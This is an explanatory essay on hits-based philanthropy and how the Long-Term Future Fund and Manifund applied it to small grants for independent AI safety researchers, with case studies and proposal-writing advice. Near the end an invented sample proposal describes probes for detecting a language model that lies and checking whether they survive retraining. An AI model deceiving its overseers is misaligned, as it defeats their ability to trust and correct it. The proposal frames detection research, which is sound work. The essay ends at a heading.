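# Hits-based giving and grants for independent AI safety researchers

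## What is hits-based giving, and when does the argument for it hold?

Hits-based giving means choosing charitable grants by expected value, and accepting that most may fail as long as a few succeed on a very large scale. A grant's expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A hit is a grant that does enough good to make up for many failed ones. Holden Karnofsky set out the approach in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The organisation changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

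Two much smaller funders later used the argument to justify speculative grants in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund, made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million, according to its parent body, EA Funds. In 2026, EA Funds announced that the LTFF was closing and that a Transformative AI Fund would take over much of its work. Manifund is a charity that gives budgets to regrantors, who award grants on their own judgement. Its *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, totalling $5.1 million. Both funders have supported independent researchers, who work without an employer and usually live on short personal grants. These applicants often have no institution behind them and little published work, so a funder that wants strong evidence first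 will turn most of them down.

### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky starts with two hypothetical grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, and the other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both would prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so Karnofsky would call them equally promising. He was willing to back work that was more than 90% likely to fail if its expected value was high enough.

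The example removes a reason to avoid risk but doesn't give a reason to prefer it. To justify a policy of looking for hits, Karnofsky also needed reasons to think that risky grants often have a higher expected value than safe ones. He drew these from the history of philanthropy, what foundations are good at, and venture capital.

Some of the most famous successes in philanthropy began as gambles, and one success on that scale could make up for a very large number of failures. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on farm yields in the developing world, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution and thereby saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early research on the combined contraceptive pill. Donors to the conservative legal movement in the United States spent heavily on long-term goals without being able to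 predict success, and changed how the legal profession operates. Karnofsky picked these cases for the size of their effects and left aside whether the effects were good.

Karnofsky acknowledges in a footnote that his examples may reflect survivorship bias, because people remember the gambles that succeeded. He replies that these donors would have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in their issues even before they gave, so he was not choosing successes from a very large group. That eases the concern a little. The history shows that hits exist, but without a failure rate we can't tell how much it costs to find them.

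Foundations usually have less money than governments and investors, so donors can easily overlook what foundations are good at. Governments have to justify their spending to a wide public, and investors have to turn a profit, but foundations face much less of either pressure. They can pay for unproven ideas, wait decades for a result, and support projects whose importance takes deep knowledge to see. If other funders have to avoid risk, a foundation that also avoids it gives up its one advantage over them.

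In comparing hits-based giving with venture capital, Karnofsky cited *Black Swan Farming*, an essay by Paul Graham (2012), the co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator. Graham estimated that the companies Y Combinator had funded were worth around $10 billion in total, and that two of them, Dropbox and Airbnb, accounted for about three quarters of that. These outcomes are heavy-tailed, meaning that a small share of them accounts for most of the total value. Graham argued that when the best outcome is a thousand times better than an ordinary one, the chance that a company will do reasonably well hardly matters to the investor. The investor has to judge the chance that it will do enormously well, which is a separate and much harder question. One investment that returned 10,000 times the stake would leave an investor with about ten times their money, even if a thousand others of the same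 size returned nothing.

The comparison is helpful, but it overstates the case for hits-based philanthropy. Investors eventually learn what their companies were worth in dollars, whereas philanthropy has no single measure of success and gets poor feedback, as Coefficient Giving itself acknowledges. A grant can also do harm well beyond the money spent, while an investor can lose only the money invested. The survivorship problem applies here too, because Graham was describing the experience of one of the world's most successful startup investors, and plenty of people have bet on strange companies without finding an Airbnb.

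### The rules Karnofsky drops and the rules he keeps

Karnofsky judged the ordinary rules of careful grantmaking by asking whether they would have discouraged something like the Green Revolution, and he concluded that several would have. He does not require strong evidence in advance, because it takes time and money to produce, and an idea that already has it has usually attracted other funders. He does not look for high odds of success, because nobody can justify high odds without strong evidence. He wants to know what experts think but will not defer to them, because he thinks an early grant that helps change expert opinion on an important question is a strong candidate for a hit. He would still take it as a bad sign if no expert agreed with him.

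The other two rules Karnofsky relaxes, full written justification and strict avoidance of conflicts of interest, are harder to give up because outsiders rely on them to check a funder's work. Staff who must defend a grant in public may avoid grants that are hard to explain, so Open Philanthropy tried having one group of people decide and another write the public account afterwards. As for conflicts of interest, Karnofsky lived with friends who shared his interest in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Barring friends from advising him or applying for money would have excluded some of the people whose opinions he valued most. If a handful of projects produce most of the impact, missing one of them could mean losing much of that impact.

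As safeguards, he proposed that staff tell the people making the decision about their connections, look for the best counter-arguments, and ask colleagues without such ties for their views. Since August 2017, however, Open Philanthropy has not written publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it funds, so if a grant fails, a reader outside the organisation has little way to tell whether it was a bold bet or a favour.

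Karnofsky still expects the person choosing grants to know the subject, its literature and its people deeply, or to have a high-trust relationship with someone who does. Without that knowledge, a funder who likes exciting projects that nobody else supports will tend to pick the ones that others passed over for good reasons. He also asks how much good a project would do if it fully met its goals, and how much damage it could do if it were misguided. The greater the possible damage, the more checking the project needs. He wants few people making each decision, because a compromise among many is usually defensible but rarely extraordinary. He would also rather give strong people money with few conditions than pay unremarkable people to carry out the funder's own plan.

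He is also wary of projects that would suit another funder. If that funder would have paid for the project a few months later, the grant has little counterfactual impact (the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it).

This describes an organisation with specialist staff. Karnofsky thought the approach suited major philanthropists better than individual donors, who would often be unable to judge such grants from what the funder published. They would have to trust the funder or give elsewhere. The LTFF was funded by donations, so it needed donors to trust it in this way.

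Karnofsky recognized that a funder who backs unpopular ideas on thin evidence and the advice of friends will seem overconfident and underinformed, and may in fact be both. He distinguished a hits-based mentality from arrogance by conduct. A good hits-based funder can be excited about an idea while saying openly that it may be wrong, and works hard to understand the case against it, whereas arrogant people jump to conclusions, are certain they are right and imply that other people's causes don't matter. He worried most about ethics, because he thought people convinced of a contrarian idea had done great harm by lying and coercing for its sake, and he wanted funders to keep to everyday honesty however large the potential benefit. These standards are useful because other people can observe whether a funder meets them, though a funder could meet them all and still pick bad grants.

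### A portfolio of $50,000 grants

Suppose a fund makes grants of $50,000, slightly above the LTFF's average of about $43,000, and each grant has a 5% chance of being a hit and otherwise achieves nothing. On average, one grant in twenty is a hit, so to break even the fund needs each hit to be worth 20 times its cost, meaning that it does as much good as $1 million would do in the best safe alternative. If the true chance is 2%, a hit must be worth 50 times its cost. The chance of getting no hits from *n* independent grants, each with probability *p* of a hit, is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

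| Chance of a hit per grant | Value a hit needs for break-even | Chance of no hit in 20 grants | Chance of no hit in 100 grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 million | 36% | 0.6% |
| 2% | $2.5 million | 67% | 13% |
| 1% | $5 million | 82% | 37% |

A funder won't know which row it is in, because nobody can reliably tell a 5% chance from a 2% chance by reading a research proposal. It will probably overestimate the chances, since the proposals that clear the bar will include a disproportionate number that it has overrated. The funder will also be slow to discover the mistake from results. Twenty failures in a row are less than twice as likely at 2% as at 5%, so after spending $1 million on twenty failed grants, it will have learned little about which chance is right.

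The possibility of harm can cancel the expected gain from a grant. Suppose a $50,000 grant has a 5% chance of producing a hit worth $1.5 million. Its expected value is $75,000, a gain of $25,000. If the grant also has a 1% chance of doing $2.5 million worth of damage, the expected damage is $25,000, which cancels the gain. If the chance of damage is 2%, $1.25 million of damage is enough to cancel it, which is less than the value of the hit.

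Downside risk is the chance that a grant does harm, as distinct from achieving nothing. EA Funds drew the same distinction for its donors, between grants that may have little or no impact and grants that are net-negative, but the risk profiles it published for its funds covered only the former. That is a significant omission for a fund that seeks hits, because tolerating harm is much worse than tolerating failure. The same grants may also carry both kinds of risk. In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), one of the LTFF's managers, speaking for the group, recalls that many of the grants they had been most excited about had also created the most legal risk for the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Legal trouble for a host is much less serious than harm to the world, but it is still a downside.

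### What has to be true

The argument needs heavy-tailed outcomes, some skill at selection, limited downside and enough grants.

The easiest of these conditions to satisfy is making enough grants. A grant's expected value doesn't depend on how many others the funder makes, so Karnofsky's 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is as good a bet for a funder that makes one such grant as for one that makes a hundred. But making many grants gives a funder a better chance of getting hits and learning from them. With 820 grants, even a 1% chance of a hit per grant would give the LTFF about eight hits on average, and Manifund's 331 would give about three. The table assumes that grants succeed or fail independently, but grants chosen by the same few people often share an assumption about which research matters, and they can all fail if that assumption is wrong.

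Heavy tails are more of an assumption. When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund, it told donors to expect most grants to return little or nothing and the occasional "home run" to make up for the rest. That is plausible for early-stage research, where one good idea can redirect a field. But Graham could measure his largest returns in dollars, and no one can do that for AI safety. If even the best grants do good worth only ten times their cost, a portfolio with a 5% hit rate does good worth only half of what was spent. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* concludes that, because giving is hits-based, a few successes can prove the value of its programme. They can do so only after someone estimates how much good they did, subtracts what would have happened anyway, and compares the remainder with the cost of every grant in the programme.

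Heavy-tailed outcomes also help a funder only if it is skilled at choosing grants. A lottery ticket has extremely heavy-tailed outcomes but is a bad purchase. Graham describes a diagram that the investor Peter Thiel drew at Y Combinator, with one circle for ideas that seem bad and another for good ideas. The best startups are in the overlap, but the vast majority of ideas that seem bad are bad, so a funder that likes strangeness for its own sake will mostly fund bad ideas.

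Caution can do just as much harm. Nuño Sempere (2021) reviewed some of the LTFF's early grants in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, and a commenter worried that a high proportion of respectable results might be a bad sign. A fund that prefers typical-looking, fairly safe proposals may filter out the outliers and then pick well among the ordinary proposals that remain. Its grants could then be several times better than the median proposal and still worse than the average one.

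A small example shows how a fund can choose carefully and still do worse than chance. Suppose there are 100 proposals of equal cost, of which 60 are worth 1 unit of good, 39 are worth 3, and one very odd proposal is worth 1,000. A fund that rejects the odd proposal and chooses perfectly among the rest gets 3 units per grant, three times the median. Choosing at random gets almost 12 on average. But if each method funds ten proposals, the random draw misses the most valuable one nine times in ten, and in those cases it almost never matches the fund's careful choices. Someone comparing the two methods on a single round of grants would therefore probably conclude, wrongly, that the fund's method is better.

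The commenter did not believe that the LTFF was in this position, and thought it implausible that the fund's decisions were worse than a lottery across all its applications, including those it rejected immediately. That seems right, given how many weak applications an open fund receives. The argument is still relevant to interpreting a fund's results. Suppose a funder expects the best fifth of its grants to produce 80% of the value, and later finds that they produced only 50%. Outcomes may be less heavy-tailed than it thought, in which case it should take fewer risks. Its selection may be missing the outliers, in which case it should take more risks. Or it may have been unlucky, which would not be very surprising because the average of a small sample from a very heavy-tailed distribution is a poor guide to the true mean. In that last case, the commenter suggested spending less time judging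 marginal grants and more time attracting good applications.

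## How did the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund apply it to individual researchers?

The LTFF's managers explained their choices most fully in 2019. That April they recommended 23 grants worth $923,150. The fund's *April 2019* report lists the 21 grants that the fund paid, worth $875,150. Private donors covered the other two. The fund's *August 2019* report lists 13 more, worth $415,697.

Three organisations received $250,000 of the April money. The other 18 grants went to named people, at an average of about $35,000 each. Some of these people wanted to run an event or build a website, but eight mainly wanted time for their own research or study.

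### Letting one manager decide

In April, the fund's five voting managers tried a new way of combining their opinions. Scoring by consensus had favoured grants that nobody was excited about, so they let each manager direct part of the money alone unless another manager vetoed the grant. Suppose all five managers give one proposal 6 out of 10, while one manager gives a second proposal 10 and the other four give it 4. The second proposal loses on average score, with 5.2, but under the new rule the manager who gave it 10 can fund it if nobody vetoes it.

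This makes sense for a fund looking for hits, as long as the enthusiastic judge has noticed something the others missed. But the most enthusiastic of five judges is also the one most likely to have overrated the proposal. A veto doesn't help much, because people tend to save vetoes for grants that look harmful and let mediocre grants through.

The rule doesn't seem to have lasted. Later in 2019 the managers were still choosing between votes and budgets. Ozzie Gooen, who had served on the fund, said in a comment on the launch of Manifund's regranting programme that by 2023 the managers were scoring proposals and funding those with a high enough average score.

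### The grant to Alex Turner

One of the April grants gave $30,000 to Alex Turner, a third-year doctoral student in computer science who was living on a teaching assistantship and wanted more time for AI safety. Turner had proposed an impact measure, a way of calculating how much an AI system changes its surroundings so that its designers can limit the change. In Turner's example, a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible would, under such a limit, stop after a few thousand.

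Oliver Habryka, the manager who wrote up the grant, also ran LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the field's discussion. He thought work on impact measures was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but he admired how Turner worked. Turner had reviewed many maths textbooks in public, started on open problems before finishing the standard reading, and asked for criticism early. He was soon producing new ideas and collaborating with DeepMind's safety team. Habryka asked readers to take the grant as an endorsement of that process, not of the research direction.

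He also relied on the judgement of researchers he trusted, who were excited about Turner's work. Without their support, he would have worried about drawing attention away from better approaches and bringing doubtful philosophical assumptions into the field, and he would not have recommended the grant, or at least not one of that size.

Karnofsky wanted to know how much good a project would do if it fully met its goals. Habryka expected little from the project but a good deal from the researcher, and he hoped that others would copy Turner's approach. A grant like this can be a hit even if the proposed research produces nothing useful. It is also harder to judge, because almost anything the researcher later achieves could be counted as a result of the grant.

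Turner finished the doctorate in 2022, moved on from impact measures to other work, including ways of steering language models, and later joined Google DeepMind as a research scientist. This is consistent with Habryka's bet on Turner as a person. But Turner already had an income and collaborators at DeepMind as a doctoral student, and might well have had the same career without the $30,000.

Habryka made a similar bet in August on David Manheim, a policy researcher who received $30,000 to study how companies and states might behave as AI becomes more powerful. Habryka was not excited about the project, but he trusted Manheim's judgement and encouraged him to work on whatever he thought best. He gave a lot of weight to Manheim's habit of reasoning in public, where other people could check it.

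### Funding whoever applied

Habryka could think of many projects he would rather have funded, but he mostly had to choose among the people who applied. In the August report he said that the projects he backed were often among the only available ones of a kind he thought important, and that they had to meet a moderate standard of quality. Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, for example, received $20,000 to spend three months testing whether she could write a novel about threats to humanity's survival. Habryka thought well of her plans and past work, and she was the only applicant proposing to use fiction in this way.

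This is a weaker argument than the one for hits. When only one person proposes a kind of project, others may have overlooked it, or they may have considered it and decided against it. The argument also gives little evidence about whether this applicant has any chance of a very large success. Habryka's best answer was that a grant can set a precedent and encourage better applicants to come forward.

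### How much the managers checked

In April, Alex Zhu, another manager, recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers. He found their research directions promising and learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with them. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation that the fund also supported, were to assess the quality of their work later. One of the three had founded a company with Zhu.

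In August, Zhu disclosed that three of the four grants he wrote up involved friends or current or former housemates. One recipient, Stag Lynn, who was living with him at the time, received $23,000 to spend a year building skills, although Zhu did not yet know which projects Lynn would pursue. Habryka added his own assessment because of the conflict of interest. Karnofsky had recommended safeguards that included disclosure and a second opinion, but the community was so small that Habryka also knew Lynn and already thought well of him.

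Habryka acknowledged that he sometimes knew little about the grants he recommended. The April grant he felt least confident about was $10,000 for Orpheus Lummis to study machine learning before starting a doctorate. He had not had time to look into Lummis's references in detail, and he accepted this partly because the grant was the smallest of the round and seemed unlikely to do much harm. In August he recommended $41,000 for AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, without first talking to its organisers as he had planned. After signing off, he discovered that some of the feedback he had relied on was about a different event. He wrote that he would not fund another camp without investigating it much more.

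Readers know about these gaps only because the managers wrote them down, but the managers soon found it hard to keep doing so. For the next round, in November 2019, Habryka explained that they had not had time for detailed write-ups and could offer only a list of grants with short reasons. The fund kept growing. It spent $1.4 million in 2020, and its *May 2021* report covers 27 grants worth $1.65 million made since November 2020.

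### What the managers said about failure

In the LTFF's August 2019 report, Habryka criticized almost every project he funded, but he warned readers not to add those criticisms up into a negative view of the round, and he called the grants strong despite their flaws. He did not write in that report that donors should expect most of the LTFF's grants to fail, though people sometimes credit him with having said so in 2019. He estimated, very roughly, that the August round was 25% less cost-effective than the April one, which implies nothing about how many grants would fail.

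Another manager, Adam Gleave, was clearer in a question session that the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) held that December. He wrote that the fund took a hits-based approach and was therefore willing to support projects that were "likely not to work out". This is a weaker claim than saying that it expected most grants to fail, as EA Funds did in 2026 about the LTFF's successor.

Gleave also justified taking these risks on individuals by arguing that employers often don't hire someone who might turn out to be either excellent or disappointing. Employers are rightly cautious, because firing people damages morale and trial periods take up a lot of supervisors' time. A grant for independent work lets that person build a portfolio that employers can judge. On this view, the grant can be useful as a trial even if the research itself isn't useful.

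The managers disagreed about how far to take this. Gleave thought it was hard to do great work alone and wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Asya Bergal was more enthusiastic, partly because there were too few openings for everyone who could do the work. Others worried about bad incentives in academia and preferred to fund people outside it.

The managers also valued what they could learn from a grant. Their April 2019 grants included $39,000 for Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. *Our grantmaking process*, published by the ARM Fund, a sister fund run by the LTFF's team, says that other funders were then sceptical of that kind of public communication and the managers wanted to find out whether it could work. That is a sound reason to fund something once, but it justifies repeating the grant only if someone looks at the results.

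### Manifund's regrantors

Manifund built a programme on the idea behind the LTFF's budget rule, so its regrantors don't have to persuade a committee. Manifund's staff check that a grant is legitimate, legal and in line with the charity's mission, but they let the regrantor judge its merits. Manifund (2025) explicitly describes this as hits-based giving, arguing that people who decide alone and are directly responsible for the outcome will make more speculative grants.

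Manifund's regranting model came from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Manifund started in 2023 with about $2 million, most of it from one anonymous donor, and 14 unpaid regrantors with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. It made every grant public, including the regrantor's name and reasons. Publicity could make regrantors more cautious, but Manifund accepts that risk so that donors can see which regrantors have judged well and give them more money.

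Another attraction is that Manifund can, when necessary, get money into a grantee's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommends the grant. Regrantors can also approach people who haven't applied, which addresses part of Habryka's complaint about having to choose only among applicants.

Gooen welcomed the programme but liked the LTFF's practice of averaging votes and thought he made better grants as part of a team. Austin Chen, one of Manifund's founders, replied that teamwork takes time and that for small grants, perhaps those below $20,000, he would rather move quickly. Another commenter objected that one of the budgets had gone to Chen's wife, who was building the website and had little grantmaking experience. Chen answered that they both needed to make grants themselves to build a good tool for it, and that he had consulted the charity's advisers before hiring her. Donors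 to most funds could not have raised such an objection, because it depended on a public record.

In 2025, 13 Manifund regrantors gave away $2 million. Manifund wanted each of them to spend at least five hours a month talking to grantees and writing up grants. If each spent exactly five hours, they gave away about $2,600 per hour of work. Manifund argues that part-time grantmakers can do well because many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. That is plausible for a regrantor who already knows a few talented people whom nobody has funded, but less so as the budget grows and the regrantor has to look beyond the people they know.

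Manifund set out to raise $2 million to $5 million for 2026. It later published a list of more than 30 people it would like as regrantors, and hoped to give each of them $50,000 if it raised $2 million. Habryka is on the list, and so is Joseph Bloom, whom Manifund had funded three years earlier.

### Joseph Bloom and Neuronpedia

In July 2023, Marcus Abramovitch, a regrantor who had managed a hedge fund, gave Bloom $25,000, which paid for six months of work. Bloom had already been an independent researcher for six months. The grant appears in Manifund's record of Abramovitch's giving. Bloom worked on mechanistic interpretability, which studies what happens inside neural networks to work out how they produce their outputs.

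In a progress report on Manifund's website, Bloom wrote that the work had gone more slowly than expected and might be redundant in some ways. He had started with models trained on sequences of actions and then switched to sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can more easily interpret. His work on sparse autoencoders turned out to matter more than the original plan. He released SAE Lens, a software library that interpretability researchers now use widely, and worked with DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for one of its models. By 2026 he was leading work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute.

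In the same month Chen gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, then an online game in which players tried to explain what individual neurons in a language model respond to. Its creator, Johnny Lin, was a former Apple engineer. On the project's page, Neuronpedia's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen wrote that he felt confident judging web apps and that this one was polished. He liked that Lin had built a working version before asking for money, and he wanted people with a record of finishing projects to work on AI safety. He had only a weak sense of whether the game would help safety research, and another commenter couldn't see how it would.

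Chen intended the money as a retroactive grant, a payment for work already done, and estimated the market cost of that work at $10,000 to $20,000. Since Lin had already delivered the product, the gamble was on what he would do next. He soon dropped the game and, after collaborating with Bloom, turned Neuronpedia into a platform for exploring sparse autoencoders. Researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic have used the platform.

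These are impressive results for $27,500, and they support Manifund's advice to "fund people, not projects", since both recipients succeeded by abandoning what they were doing when the money arrived. Manifund's share of the credit is less clear. Its payment was Neuronpedia's first funding, but another funder approved $25,000 soon afterwards. By February 2024 all of that money had run out, and Lin was paying the costs himself until the LTFF funded the project. The LTFF's grant may well have mattered more to Neuronpedia's survival. Manifund has a stronger claim to credit in Bloom's case, because its $25,000 paid for six months of full-time work. Manifund also chose both examples in 2026, when looking for the best of its hundreds of past grants, so they are weak evidence of how a typical grant turned out.

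The LTFF gave Logan Smith $40,000 for six months of similar work. Its managers wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund (2024) payout report that Smith's work closely resembled research that Anthropic later published. They also believed that Anthropic had since hired some of the independent researchers they had funded to study sparse autoencoders.

### The LTFF in late 2026

The LTFF is now spending the last of its money. Its managers planned to distribute up to three quarters of the remaining balance themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking platform that Habryka started. Evaluators on the platform rank projects, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. The first round was expected to give away $15 million to $25 million from several donors. The rest of the LTFF's balance goes to the Transformative AI Fund as seed money.

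In *Closing the LTFF*, the manager who announced the closure said that he and his colleagues had other work that seemed more valuable. He had also narrowed the range of grants he would consider because of the legal risk to the fund's host, which grants to individuals could increase. The managers retired the fund's name because they thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and a new team had not yet earned that reputation. By the same reasoning, the LTFF's successes give donors to the new fund some evidence that small, speculative grants can work, but not that the new team will choose well.

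The Transformative AI Fund has a full-time team. EA Funds expects the fund's grants to be typically below $150,000, accepts applications at any time, and plans to publish quarterly reports. Individuals can still apply, but the fund puts more emphasis on starting new organisations, which it considers scarcer than money.

### What changed from Karnofsky's model

The LTFF and Manifund applied Karnofsky's argument to much smaller grants than he had in mind, which makes thorough investigation harder to justify. If checking an applicant thoroughly takes $2,500 worth of someone's time, it adds 25% to the cost of a $10,000 grant but less than 2% to the cost of a $150,000 one. A small funder can therefore reasonably check less and accept more failures. However, the possible harm doesn't necessarily shrink with the grant. Habryka's worry that Turner's research could divert the field would apply equally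 to a $30,000 grant and a $300,000 one.

The LTFF and Manifund also changed who made the decisions. The LTFF deliberately relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work they funded, and Manifund went further by asking its grantmakers for only a few hours a month. Part-time grantmakers can meet Karnofsky's demand for deep knowledge of a field and its people, sometimes better than full-time staff could. But they have less time to test their impressions, and the applicants they know best are often friends or colleagues.

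Funding individuals also makes it harder to tell what a grant achieved. An organisation usually continues the work it was funded to do and can report on it, but a researcher may change topic within months and take a job within a year, as Gleave hoped many would. The funder then has to decide how much of the researcher's later career to credit to a six-month grant.

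## What does it mean for a researcher writing a proposal?

The funders that now support individual researchers require very little in written applications. Lightcone Commons, which is distributing most of the LTFF's remaining money, requires four sections: what the applicant is working on, what they would do with funding, who is involved, and logistical details. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, applicants can structure the first three however they like and keep editing after they submit. Manifund lets anyone post a public proposal.

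In *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds*, a guest manager of one of the LTFF's sister funds wrote that an application should take less than two hours once the applicant has a plan. The manager added that polish didn't matter and that some successful applicants had spent ten minutes. The difficult part is working out what a hits-based funder needs to know.

### What to put in the proposal

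Leo Gao, an AI lab employee who gives $10,000 grants with Manifund's help, wants projects that are "big if true" and that other funders might hesitate to support, as long as applicants can justify how the projects contribute. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Proposal Writing Guidelines* warn that reviewers often can't see why the project in an otherwise well-written proposal would matter to society. An applicant should therefore describe the best plausible result and each step towards it, including who would use the research and what they would do differently. The steps also have to be achievable within the budget. In 2019, Habryka turned down applicants who wanted to achieve something highly ambitious with very few resources.

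He also turned down some plans that would probably have gone well, because the applicants had not accounted for the harm they might do and he had no time to discuss it with them. An applicant who describes the worst plausible result therefore gives the funder evidence about their own judgement as well as about the project.

Manifund asks applicants what other funding they are getting, and the guest manager advised them to name every other funder they had approached. If nobody else has paid for the work, the proposal should explain why. EA Funds points out that many institutional funders don't make grants as small as $25,000, which is a good reason for a promising pilot to lack funding. Saying that nobody else understands the idea is a weaker explanation, because that is also true of many bad ideas.

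Manifund also asks about the applicant's track record and the most likely causes of failure. A good answer to the second question includes an early sign that the project isn't working, preferably one that is easy to check. The guest manager suggested proposing a smaller version of the project first, or offering a range of budgets. Funders sometimes pay for small tests like this. On Manifund, Austin Chen recommended $1,500 for an attempt to build a company run by AI, which he thought was a reasonable amount for an experiment.

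### Why high upside doesn't win a grant

A proposal competes with everything else the fund could spend its money on. In the discussion of a Long-Term Future Fund (2023) report, one manager described imagining a grant barely worth making, then asking whether a proposal's money would do more good if spent on several such grants. On this test, a $60,000 proposal has to do more good than three barely worthwhile grants of $20,000. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $20 million worth of good, its expected value is only $20,000, so the three smaller grants would be the better choice.

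The funder has to estimate that chance, which depends heavily on the applicant. Habryka guessed in 2019 that if he knew nothing beyond the application, and the plan required real skill, he needed at least 5 and often 10 extra hours to interview the applicant, collect testimonials and examine the case. Without that work, he expected the average grant to be net negative. The fund had received almost 100 applications. If half had passed a first look, vetting them this way would have added 250 to 500 hours to the 80 or so the round already required. The fund's managers were volunteers with other jobs.

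Habryka gave no data for the claim that unvetted grants do more harm than good, and it seems too strong, since weak research usually goes unread. But even if grants to unvetted strangers only tend to waste money, a funder still has to turn down most such applicants. Habryka admitted that he had rejected some good plans because he had no quick way to assess the people who proposed them.

Referrals and visible public work matter so much because they save the funder those hours. In 2019, one applicant had a referral from the economist Tyler Cowen. Habryka had exchanged emails with Cowen only once, but had seen enough of his writing and grantmaking to trust his judgement. He still gave the referral less weight than he might have, because he didn't know how readily Cowen gave them. An applicant is therefore better off with a referee whose judgement the funder can already assess, and who can describe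 in detail what the applicant did.

### The advantage of being known

Several people objected to this at the time. One wanted a fund where getting a grant did not depend heavily on living near a grantmaker or otherwise knowing one. Another suggested that the managers judge proposals blind if they had no time to vet applicants.

Habryka replied that he had never interacted directly with about six of the 14 grantees he had written up. He was also the only manager living full-time in the San Francisco Bay Area, because the fund had deliberately chosen managers with separate networks. He said he looked for applicants who had shown good judgement in public, for instance on LessWrong, or whom someone he trusted could vouch for.

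This answers the charge of funding friends well, but it only partly answers the complaint about networks. According to Habryka, the large majority of applicants had a second-degree connection to someone on the team. A capable researcher who doesn't post on the right forums, and knows nobody who does, would still have been a stranger to them. Judging proposals blind would be fairer to that researcher, but it would mean ignoring evidence about the person, which was often the best reason to make the grant.

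Regranting is meant to reach more applicants by drawing on more people's networks. Manifund argues that contacts, location and expertise limit what any one grantmaker can see, so it has given budgets to some less-connected people as well as to well-known ones. In 2023 Chen asked for money to fund 5 to 20 "offbeat" regrantors, some of whom might have no ties to effective altruism. Having more regrantors raises the chance that one of them knows a given applicant, but applicants whom none of them know are still at a disadvantage.

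The LTFF's managers also wanted to preserve a place where people could apply "without needing an introduction", as they wrote in *Closing the LTFF*, and they expected the Transformative AI Fund to provide roughly that. The new fund's full-time staff should have more time for applicants they don't know than the LTFF's volunteers did.

### Robert Long's $7,200

Robert Long is a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. In 2023 he had ideas for experiments that needed access to the most advanced models, and he considered asking a contact at a leading AI company for it. Besides access, he needed a desk and almost no engineering time. He decided not to ask yet because he was busy, the request might be annoying, and a similar request a few months earlier had more or less been turned down.

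Joel Becker, a Manifund regrantor, found it "preposterous" that one of the world's top experts on the subject was unsure whether to ask. He had been nudging Long towards the experiments for months, and that October he gave Long $7,200. *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood* proposed that Long spend five weeks on a research strategy and on experiments. Becker estimated that media requests and applications for jobs and funding would otherwise take 20 hours of Long's week, or 100 hours over the five weeks. He rounded this up to 120 and paid $60 an hour. Other donors brought the total to about $12,000.

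Long later called the grant "absolutely clutch" on his Manifund page. He finished a paper on using AI systems' reports about themselves to investigate their moral status. A year after the grant, he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out the first officially commissioned welfare evaluation of a frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Long was already working on the paper when he received the grant, so the money probably sped it up rather than made it possible, and Becker doubted that Long needed the funding.

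The proposal was thin. Long's list of likely failures included family problems, other work and poor planning, but not the possibility that the experiments would find nothing. This hardly mattered, because Becker had shared a house with him for a couple of months and already knew the case for funding him. If a stranger had submitted the same text, the funder would still have had to do most of those 5 to 10 hours of work.

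If someone as well placed as Long hesitated to ask, many less established people probably never ask. Applying is usually worthwhile for them, because even with a 5% chance of getting $40,000, a two-hour application is worth $2,000 on average.

### An invented proposal, written twice

Both versions of the following proposal are invented, including the numbers. The first is vague:

> I will spend six months using interpretability to detect deception in AI systems. Success could solve one of the central problems in AI safety and help prevent a catastrophe. I am asking for $45,000.

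The second describes a project that somebody could check:

> Researchers can sometimes tell that a language model is lying by using a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. I want to know whether a probe still works after the developer retrains the model. If it does, companies could rely on one probe through many updates. The main danger is that they trust a probe without noticing that it has stopped working, so I will publish failures as prominently as successes. In the first month I will test probes on two small open models, before and after retraining. If accuracy falls below 70% on both (guessing would score 50%), I will stop, publish the result and return the unspent money. I think there is a 50% chance of getting past this stage. I would then spend five months on larger models. Overall, I think there is a 20% chance that the method works on those, and a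 3% chance that a company uses it to catch a serious problem. I need $45,000, which covers $6,500 a month for six months of living costs and tax, and $6,000 for computing. The first month costs $7,000 of that. Two larger funders told me they don't make grants this small. The code from my last probe experiment is public, and a researcher who has used it will give me a reference.

The stopping point makes the second version a much better bet. If the funder were committed to spending the full $45,000 for a 3% chance of a hit, the hit would have to be worth $1.5 million for the grant to break even. With the stopping point, the funder spends only $7,000 half the time, so the expected cost is $26,000 and the hit needs to be worth about $870,000. (This assumes that the first test never stops a project that would have succeeded.)

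The applicant made up the 3%, so it isn't evidence, but stating it helps a reader who knows the field see which step they disagree with. For example, someone who thinks retraining nearly always breaks probes can replace the 50% with 10% and reject the proposal for a clear reason.

### The temptation to exaggerate

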